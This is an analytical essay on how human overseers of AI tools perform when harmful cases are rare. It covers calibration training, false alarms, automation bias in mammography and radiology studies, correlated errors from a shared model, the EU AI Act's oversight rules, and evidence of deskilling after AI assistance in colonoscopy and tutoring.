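The Indian study stands out, but everyone in it saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it. If the second set was easier, discrimination would have risen without any learning. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, swapping the sets for half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination or distrust. Their participants came from an online panel instead of Indian universities, which could also explain the different result.

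*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes four replications by separate teams. In all four, the game lowered belief in true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount as belief in false ones.

The game's supporters have replied with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants in total. They found that the training consistently improved discrimination and did not make people more distrustful. Sander van der Linden co-wrote both this paper and the first evaluation of *Bad News*.

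Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this strong evidence and moved back toward thinking that the training works. But he is concerned that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as using false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, running more experiments of the same kind won't fix it. He also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues, which found that people became more skeptical but no better at telling true from false.

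The independent tests deserve more weight than their size suggests, because overseers will face material that the trainers did not write. But they mostly test one game, while the larger analysis also covers videos, so the dispute remains open for this kind of training as a whole. Practice on examples may not help either. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023), people practiced telling true news from fake and received feedback. According to the later review by Seabrooke and colleagues, this did not make them better at telling the two apart.

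Distrust is sometimes justified. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham object to it partly because rejecting true information about vaccines can do more harm than believing that 5G towers cause COVID-19. For someone looking for dangerous cases, though, missing one can do more harm than a false alarm. But if an organization pays for training to help overseers tell dangerous cases from safe ones, and it only makes them more suspicious of everything, the organization could have achieved the same result by lowering the threshold for flagging a case. To tell which effect the training had, it needs to test overseers on both safe and dangerous cases before and after the training, with equally hard cases each time.

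### When most alarms are false

False alarms waste time. They can also weaken the response to later alarms, which engineers call the cry-wolf effect. In the example with 100,000 cases, one flag in 34 was real before the training and one in 76 afterward. The people who follow up those flags are also overseers looking for rare bad cases among thousands of safe ones, and they usually find out soon whether each alarm was real.

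Under those conditions, people in search experiments become most reluctant to say they have found something. The same is probably true of people who check alarms, but the experiments did not study alarms, so this is an inference from a similar task.

False alarms are also associated with less cooperation later among patients. Applied Radiology's *False-Positive Mammography Results May Discourage Women from Future Screenings* describes a study of more than 3.5 million mammograms. After a negative result, 77% of women came back for their next screening, compared with 61% after a false alarm that required further tests. The women may have stayed away because of fear or inconvenience rather than disbelief, and their position is quite different from that of a professional reviewer.

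Even moderate discounting could cancel the benefit of the training. Suppose that before the training, overseers flagged 60 bad cases and reviewers acted on 90% of them, stopping 54. After the training, overseers flag 80. If reviewers now act on fewer than 67.5% of those, they stop fewer bad cases than before and also have to handle nearly 4,000 more false alarms.

The overseers' own hit rate would not capture this, since it measures only whether they flag a case. An organization should follow seeded cases through to the final decision. It can also attach a probability to each flag, so that reviewers don't learn to treat a strong suspicion like a weak one.

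### A warning for people who already worry

General warnings can cause the same problem with estimates. Many people have heard that humans underrate disasters, and an AI tool could easily repeat this to every overseer. The warning would help overseers who do underrate them. But people who read about risks often give them too much weight, and people often overstate small probabilities when asked to estimate them.

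Suppose the true annual risk of a disaster is 0.1%, and a warning leads three overseers to triple their estimates. The penalties below are based on the logarithmic score and given in thousandths of a nat.

| Estimate before | Cost | Estimate after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.4 | 0.03% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.3% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 6.7 | 3% | 26.0 |

The warning improves the first overseer's estimate, makes a perfect estimate wrong, and makes the worst estimate much worse. The average loss more than triples, from 2.7 to 9.1. A manager who only wanted everyone to take the risk more seriously would see that all three estimates rose and might call the warning a success.

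These figures are invented, but general warnings do seem to affect people whether or not they need them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The calibration course for intelligence analysts likewise made them less confident even where they were already underconfident.

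The alternative is to measure each person's judgment first. Disasters are too rare to use for this, but problems with a calculable answer are easy to produce. Williams, Santana and Hegdé gave such problems to 28 radiologists and 25 people without medical training. Each problem stated whether a detection tool had flagged a woman's mammogram, how often the tool flagged women with cancer and women without it, and how common cancer was. Participants then judged the probability that the woman had cancer.

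If 0.4% of women have cancer, and the tool flags 90% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it, a flagged woman has about a 3.5% chance of having cancer. Someone who answers 90% is ignoring the base rate and needs to be taught to use it, but the same lesson would reinforce the error of someone who answers 0.4%, who is ignoring the flag.

A person may overestimate risks that can be calculated and underestimate unfamiliar ones that can't, or the reverse. An organization should therefore test people with several kinds of question, including past forecasts whose outcomes are known. It should correct the estimates only of people whose answers are clearly too high or too low overall.

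## Deference to the tool when bad cases are rare

An overseer who works with an AI tool can give its answer too much or too little weight relative to their own judgment. Deference, also called over-reliance or automation bias, means adopting the tool's answer in place of one's own assessment. The right weight is hard to learn when bad cases are rare, because even a good tool is then usually wrong when it flags a case and almost never wrong when it doesn't.

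### What a flag is worth when 1% of cases are bad

Suppose a tool has a d' of 2.2 and a neutral criterion, so it flags 86% of bad cases and 14% of safe ones. The share of its flags that are right (the positive predictive value) depends heavily on how common bad cases are.

| Prevalence | Flags that are right | Unflagged cases that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 86% |
| 10% | 41% | 98.3% |
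| 1% | 6% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.98% |

The tool is equally good at telling bad cases from good ones in every row. A buyer who tries it on a balanced test set will see results like those in the first row, but staff will get results like those in the third or fourth.

When 1% of cases are bad, more than half of the overseers who check ten flags will find that all ten are false. Of those who pass 100 unflagged cases, about 85% will have passed no bad ones, and the rest will probably never find out that they passed one. People therefore learn from experience both to ignore flags and to trust the absence of a flag.

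Both lessons are partly true, but each goes too far. A flag raises the chance that a case is bad from 1% to 6%. By the threshold rule, that is enough to act on if a miss is more than about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. The 99.8% of unflagged cases that are safe is less impressive than it sounds, since 99% of all cases are safe anyway, and the tool still misses 14 of every 100 bad cases.

Making the tool stricter doesn't solve the problem. If it were strict enough for half of its flags to be right at this prevalence, it would catch only 29% of the bad cases.

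The next table adds an overseer who, working alone, catches 70% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It shows what happens in 10,000 cases, 100 of them bad, if the overseer and the tool make their errors independently.

| Who decides | Bad cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 70 | 495 |
| Tool alone | 86 | 1,343 |
| A flag from either one counts | 96 | 1,771 |
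| The overseer looks only at what the tool flags | 61 | 67 |

An overseer who stops looking at unflagged cases catches fewer bad ones than they would without the tool. The last row also has very few false alarms, so a manager who can see false alarms but not misses might mistake that arrangement for the best one.

### More misses where the tool marks nothing

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at the University of Warwick that comes close to these conditions. Each of 24 volunteers judged 5,000 mammograms, 100 of which (2%) had a cancer pasted in. A red box imitated the mark of a detection tool. On the images with a cancer, the box surrounded the cancer in 60, was in the wrong place in 20, and was missing from 20. It also appeared on 1,170 of the safe images. Only 4.8% of the boxes therefore surrounded a cancer, while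 99.5% of the images without a box were safe.

The volunteers also judged 200 images at a prevalence of 50%. The last row below comes from a separate experiment in which other people searched for the same kind of cancer without a tool.

| | Misses at 2% prevalence | Misses at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| No box | 25.8% | 1.7% |
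| No tool in use | 10.2% | 0.7% |

Wrong and missing boxes did little harm when cancers were common, but when cancers were rare, people missed a quarter of the cancers shown without a box. Weighted by how often each situation occurred, the miss rate with the tool was about 11.5%, no better than the 10.2% without it. That comparison is rough, because the group without a tool judged only 1,000 images at low prevalence and may have been less tired. The results may also understate the harm from misplaced boxes, because people only had to say whether a cancer was present, so anyone who believed a misplaced box still got credit for finding the cancer.

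The same pattern appeared when people searched for several kinds of cancerous and benign masses, which is closer to a radiologist's job. When cancer was rare, people using the tool missed 3% of the cancers that had a correct box, 24% of those with a misplaced box and 16% of those with no box. People without the tool missed 20%. The tool also seemed to increase false alarms in this harder task. People without it raised false alarms on 13% of safe images, while people with it did so on 32% of safe images that had no box and 47% of those that had one. But in another group, who used the boxes when cancer was common, these rates were only 7% and 11%, so the very high rates may be due more to the first group of volunteers than to the tool.

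### Radiologists given wrong advice

Professionals also defer to AI tools. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in July 2026 in which ten trained readers judged 60 cases, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But on 14 safe cases that the tool wrongly flagged, they correctly passed 39%, up from 21% unaided.

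These two lessons follow from the arithmetic above, but the readers had not learned them from this set of cases. Two thirds of the cases were cancers, and the tool missed the cancer in 14 cases but correctly found nothing in only 6, so the absence of a flag deserved very little trust. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI, so they may have brought their trust in the tool with them.

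The improvement on wrongly flagged cases may have come from the suspicion score the tool gave each area it marked, because a low score could reassure people when a flag alone would not. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the tool marked three areas, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that mammogram without the tool, but only two did with it.

Adnan Taib and colleagues, who ran the study, concluded that readers searched less when the tool failed to highlight the right area. Eye tracking gives this some support, but the change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. The readers' fixations also became slightly shorter. AuntMinnie links the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, while Hall and the conference abstract *Automation bias in action* (2026) link them to the false flags. If the false flags are the right link, readers may have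 dismissed them more quickly. The sample was small, and everyone read the cases unaided first, so the order could explain part of any difference.

Wrong advice did even more damage in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

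Ten correct suggestions in a row were enough to lead people to defer to the tool. When bad cases are rare, a tool builds a much longer record of apparent success just by not flagging safe cases.

The most direct test of whether forming an opinion first protects people from wrong AI advice comes from Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of these cases. When they read the examination first, they changed their reading to match the wrong advice in 33.9%.

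Both rates fell to about 17% when the tool also displayed heatmaps of the areas that had influenced its answer. But the radiologists did the readings with heatmaps last, after they had already read the same examinations with the AI, so they may have become more wary of it. Half of the examinations showed cancer, and the AI's error rate was far higher than a hospital would accept. Pesapane and colleagues say the result demonstrates that radiologists can be misled, and make no claim about how often this happens in practice.

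People can also act on a tool's judgment while keeping their own opinion. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors in training rated breast images and chose what to do next after seeing a wrong risk estimate from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. An organization that checks only whether its overseers' ratings are correct would miss this.

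### Too little weight on good advice

All these experiments concern cases where the advice was wrong. On average across all advice, professionals may well give it too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five specialists.

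The AI system alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved toward them, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history, however, reduced their errors by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI system lacked. An ideal combination of the radiologists and the AI system would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

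To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probabilities for the same patient with and without AI. This formula fitted best:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds without AI)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A radiologist who reasoned ideally would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI adds to what they already know.

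Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI supplies new evidence that is ten times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. The radiologist's estimate should rise to about 71%, but with the fitted weights it rises only to 35%.

A person who makes only this mistake still benefits from the tool, because they adjust their estimate in the right direction, just not far enough. The radiologists' second mistake was worse. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, the radiologist's own estimate is 35% and the AI's is 30%. Because the AI's estimate is lower, it should usually lower the radiologist's estimate or leave it about the same. But 30% is well above the base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate, to about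 45% with the fitted weights.

The real data show the same thing. When the AI put the probability of a disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them, and became less accurate. They became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability. The gains and losses canceled out, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

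These findings are compatible with deference. A radiologist who gives every prediction about a quarter of its proper weight will waste a lot of good advice and still change some borderline decisions because of bad advice. Telling the radiologist to trust the tool less would waste even more good advice, and telling them to trust it more would not teach them which predictions repeat what they have already seen.

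Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is better to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless someone can correct these mistakes. That may be right for common findings, but for rare and severe risks it would usually mean letting the AI clear the cases it is most confident about. No person would see the bad cases among them unless the organization had someone check a sample.

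### When every overseer consults the same model

Organizations often rely on several overseers so that one can catch what another misses. A shared tool can weaken this protection even while it improves each person's results.

Suppose three overseers each miss 20% of bad cases, independently, so that all three miss the same bad case 0.8% of the time. Now suppose they get the tool from the first table, which misses 14%, and each of them adopts its answer half the time, at random, and otherwise judges alone. Each person's miss rate falls to about 17%, but the chance that all three miss the same case rises to 3.1%, nearly four times what it was, because they now tend to miss the cases that the tool misses. Testing each overseer separately would show the drop in individual misses but not the rise in shared ones.

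Estimates have the same problem. If the errors of n people are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. Ten overseers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. The forecasters with the deliberately biased assistant may be an example: leaving out the Bitcoin question, they did better individually, but their median forecast was worse.

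Agreement among overseers also becomes less informative when they use the same tool. If ten overseers independently put a risk near 0.1%, that is some reason to believe it, but if all ten have asked the same model, their agreement may be little more than one opinion, and they can easily make the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence several times. Consulting a second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's, and language models share at least the tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. It is safer to keep some overseers away from the tool, or to collect everyone's estimate before anyone consults it.

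### Judging first, or asking for the cue

Researchers at Warwick later tested whether the timing of the cue changes how people use it. Two groups of 20 people searched mammograms for cancers at a prevalence of 10%. In one session, the red box appeared with the image for everyone. In the other, everyone gave a verdict first. The first group could then ask for the box, while the second group always saw it and could then change their answer.

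| Group | When the box appeared | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| First | On request, after a verdict | 32% | 17% |
| Second | With the image | 29% | No detectable difference |
| Second | Always, after a verdict | 21% | No detectable difference |

People who could choose whether to see the box asked for it on only 34% of images. They raised fewer false alarms but lost much of the tool's help, and their misses rose most on images where the box would have been correct. Hiding a cue until someone asks for it may therefore amount to switching the tool off for most cases.

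Judging first worked better. The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place, but people missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers instead of 6%. Judging first made no detectable difference to cancers without a box, the kind of failure that most worries an overseer of rare risks. It also didn't detectably improve d', which is hard to reconcile with fewer misses and no more false alarms.

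Judging first gave the Milan radiologists almost no protection. Perhaps a box in the wrong place is easy to reject once someone has found the cancer, while a rating one category away from their own seems like a reasonable second opinion. A first verdict protects more reliably if it affects the final decision. For example, an organization could let an overseer's own flag stand even when the tool finds nothing, so that the tool can add flags but not remove them. The third row of the table for 10,000 cases gives the results of this rule, which are 96 catches and 1,771 false alarms. The rule will help less if people search carelessly the first time because they expect the tool to catch what they miss.

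### Warnings, wording and reasons

A warning is easy to give, but a mild one may have almost no effect. In another Warwick experiment, 20 people read that the cues were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly, and 20 others read that the cues greatly help. The two groups performed about the same.

A much blunter warning, which said that the cues were often incorrect and told people to ignore them, did have an effect. At a prevalence of 50%, people who read it missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms when the box was wrong. At 10%, they raised fewer false alarms but did not miss fewer cancers. The boxes still influenced people who had been told to ignore them. The comparison group had been told that the cues were accurate and that they should use them, so some of the difference could come from that praise rather than from the warning.

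A warning could also make people reject correct advice. The blunt warning did not detectably increase misses when the red box was right, but people can dismiss a written argument more easily than they can overlook a red box on an image. In a 2026 experiment with 2,144 people, a warning that an AI model was biased made it 28% less persuasive. That reduction is a loss whenever the model is right, so anyone testing a warning should include correct advice as well as incorrect advice. A general warning could easily do harm with professionals like Agarwal's radiologists, who already give good predictions too little weight.

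The wording of the tool's message also matters. The Warwick researchers replaced the box with a line of text and tested four versions on 152 people, again at a prevalence of 10%. On suspicious images, the message was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely"). The other images carried either no message or the opposite one. People missed the fewest cancers when the message was definite and the other images had none. They relied on the tool more when every image carried a message. False alarms did not differ between the versions.

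This is a reason not to print "no problem found" on every case the tool passes. It is weaker evidence for using definite wording. A different group of people used each version, no group worked without a tool, and people using one tentative version strangely missed more of the cancers it marked than of those it didn't.

Requiring overseers to write down their reasons has the least support, since none of these experiments tested it. Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists document their impression before they see the AI's answer, but they did not test that as a remedy. Organizations would also be tempted to ask for reasons when someone dismisses a flag, but the misses that deference causes are mostly among unflagged cases, and there are too many of those to explain one by one.

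An organization could collect bad cases that its tool is known to miss, seed some of them into the real work without a flag, and tell overseers afterward which ones they let through. None of these studies tried this. The organization would need to update the collection regularly, because software updates change what a tool misses. For the same reason, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends in an editorial that Hall quotes that each institution regularly test its AI system on its own separate set of cases.

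The EU's AI Act requires less than this. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. After a postponement in 2026, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Awareness alone is a modest goal, because the mild warning at Warwick made people aware of the danger without changing their behavior.

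For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. How much the second check adds depends on whether the second person examines the evidence afresh or starts from the score the first person saw.

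## When the tool is taken away

A person who has to override a tool or check its answer from scratch needs skill that does not depend on the tool. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence. But Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how those people are to stay competent while AI does the routine work.

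Performance can drop when a tool is switched off even if the overseer has lost no skill. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of bad cases before getting a tool, 90% with it and 70% when it is off again. Switching it off lowers the catch rate by 20 percentage points, but the overseer is as good as before. If the last figure is 60%, the overseer has become worse. And if colleagues who never had the tool have meanwhile improved from 70% to 75%, using it has lowered the overseer's unaided catch rate by 15 points, not 10. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, therefore recommends separately measuring what the tool adds now and how having used it changes later work without it.

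### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

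In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate on days without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centers.

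A before-and-after comparison like this can show that the same doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients, but not why. The detection rate depends on both how many patients have adenomas and how many of those patients the doctors catch. If 40% of patients had adenomas throughout (an invented figure), the doctors went from catching 71% of them to catching 56%. But if the doctors caught 71% throughout, a fall in the share of patients with adenomas from 40% to about 32% would produce the same detection rates.

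The patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not adjust for it, and busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

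The results with the AI on also raise doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. If the AI helped and only unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. The doctors may have become less careful on all days, fewer patients may have had adenomas, or the 3-point gap may be due to chance.

Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of roughly half. This weakens a common objection to the study, raised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that such similar rates are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

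Similar centers that did not introduce AI during those months would have shown how much detection changed for other reasons.

### Studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures below show the share of patients found to have a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes in these figures can be compared with the changes in the Polish figures.

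| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, their odds of finding one were about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34, adjusted for differences between doctors), so using the AI had not trained them to find more without it. Experienced doctors' detection rates did not change significantly at any stage.

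Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their results differ from Poland's. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once people work alone again. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The difference between the odds ratios for experienced doctors, 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in Norway, could also be chance (p is about 0.07, calculated from the published intervals).

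The Norwegian study had no comparison group either. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and they should have improved with practice during that time. The patients in the last phase were also older, and older people have more polyps. An unchanged result could therefore hide a decline in skill. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

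*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same. This is the longest follow-up and is reassuring, but nobody knows how much the doctors would have improved if the hospital had never installed AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study covered one hospital, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its research team.

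### Fifteen minutes of help

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of changing patients. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of problems online. Some participants had a sidebar chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

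| Task | People analyzed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the chatbot. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak students remained in the AI group. The second experiment screened people before they had any help, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6.

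In the reading task, people who had used AI gave up more often and made more mistakes when they answered. They got 16% of the problems wrong, compared with 10% in the other group.

These results do not show that anyone lost a skill they already had. The comparison group had just practiced on similar problems without help, while many people in the AI group had let the chatbot do the work. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. Those people later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints or clarifications. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them could have contributed to the gap.

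Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after removing the AI and did not pay them for correct answers. Professionals whose mistakes have consequences may be less inclined to give up. Evidence on longer use is less rigorous. Trattner describes a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, in which adopting AI was associated with higher homework scores but lower scores in closed-book exams. That study was not randomized, and the month-long misinformation study had no control group.

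### Who keeps practicing while help is available

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, looked more closely at what people do when they can ask for help. In their study, 124 people solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask an AI for the position of one object at a time, and each request lost them fewer points in one group than in the other.

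All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. We would expect this order if help displaces practice, but the difference between no help and cheap help is weak evidence (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI.

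People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no detectable difference. Each extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterward. But people chose when to ask, so the pattern may reflect fast learners needing help later.

Other designs have left people better off without the tool:

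- Breast ultrasound. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomized study of 12 trainee radiologists. After training, those who had learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, close to the 54 of those taught by an expert and well above the 38 of those who had studied alone.
- Surgery. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practiced stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while an AI system showed them the path an expert would take. They did better than a control group in three sessions without guidance.
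- Mathematics. Trattner reports that unrestricted chatbot help lowered high-school students' later unaided scores in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, but that a tutor designed to guide students without doing the work for them largely avoided this harm.

The radiology and surgery trainees were learning a new skill from a tool set up to teach it, while the Polish doctors were using AI for work they already knew how to do. The surgery trainees also had to perform repeatedly with the guidance turned off.

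Whether AI appears to help also depends on the comparison group. Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which people later score 70% after practicing with AI, 70% after practicing without it and 60% after no practice. Practicing with AI is better than not practicing, but no better than practicing without it. The radiology result likewise favors AI over studying alone, but it does not show that AI beats a good teacher.

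Working overseers could keep practicing if they judged every case before seeing the tool's answer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung-scan studies, argues that this order preserves radiologists' own skills, but it did not measure them. Reading this way took about 78 seconds longer per scan, though the difference could be due to chance.

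### Lost practice, lower effort or shifted expectations

People could do worse after using a tool for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | What happens | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | People forget, or never learn, how to recognize bad cases | They still do badly when they have good reason to try hard, and recover only with practice |
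| Lower effort | People can still do the task but search less | They spend less time on each case, and recover at once when a reward depends on the result |
| Shifted expectations | After seeing instant answers, people feel that unaided work takes too long | A slow tool that gives the same answers does less harm than a fast one |

Liu and colleagues think shifted expectations may partly explain the extra skipping. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up too early. Their experiments didn't test either idea. A simple first test would compare a fast chatbot with an equally good slow one, since both would displace about the same amount of practice.

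In Poland, lost practice is the least convincing explanation. The doctors each did about 42 examinations without AI in the first period and 34 in the second, a drop of only 18%. It is hard to believe that this would erode a skill built up over decades. If the fall in performance was real and not due to different patients, lower effort is a more likely cause, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused. Inspection times could have helped test this explanation.

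An organization can separate effort from skill by testing its overseers in two ways with the tool off. An announced test shows what they can do, because people try hard when they know they are being tested. Unannounced test cases, planted in their regular work, show what they do on an ordinary day. Overseers who do well on the announced test but badly on the planted cases need a reason to look harder rather than training. Those who do badly on both need practice.

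### Why rare cases hide the loss

Adenomas are common. The Polish doctors found them in 371 of 1,443 patients, and the study's findings were still open to dispute. If one case in 1,000 were bad, 1,443 cases would contain only one or two bad ones.

Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 cases, 10 of them bad, and used to catch 7 of the bad ones. A decline as steep as the one in Poland would reduce that to about 5.5. The number of catches varies by more than this by chance alone. An organization would need to compare about 440,000 cases from before the decline with another 440,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the change from the number of catches. It would also have to know that bad cases had not become rarer in the meantime.

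The usual performance figures may even improve. If the overseer starts giving up on cases early, and hits fall from 7 to 5 and false alarms from 500 to 300, accuracy rises from 95% to 97% even though d' falls from about 2.2 to 1.9. In Liu's experiments, giving up was recorded because people had to press "skip", but an overseer who gives up on a case passes it as safe, which is nearly always correct.

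A steady overall detection rate can also hide a decline in detecting the most dangerous cases. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancers more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it, and suggests that the AI drew attention to trivial growths. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use the AI, so the patients may have differed, and the comparison concerns the effect of using the tool, not of losing it. Still, the overall rate did not reveal the difference, because small adenomas greatly outnumber cancers. If an organization counts minor and severe problems together, it could similarly miss a decline in how well an overseer detects severe problems without the tool.

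### Keeping skill in reserve

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to explain why a better tool can leave an organization more exposed when the tool fails. The more errors the tool catches, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while it is running, so an organization that weighs costs against benefits will pay for less practice. In their example, which uses invented values, staff with a mediocre tool catch 87% of errors while it works and 75% when it first fails. Staff with an excellent tool catch 99% while it works and 21.5% when it first fails.

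Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first cases. If people lose 10% of their skill per month and new training takes four months to help, they need to start about 37% above the required level to avoid falling below it in the meantime. Accepting more false alarms helps immediately. In the same example, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% during the outage raises detection from 21.5% to about 51%.

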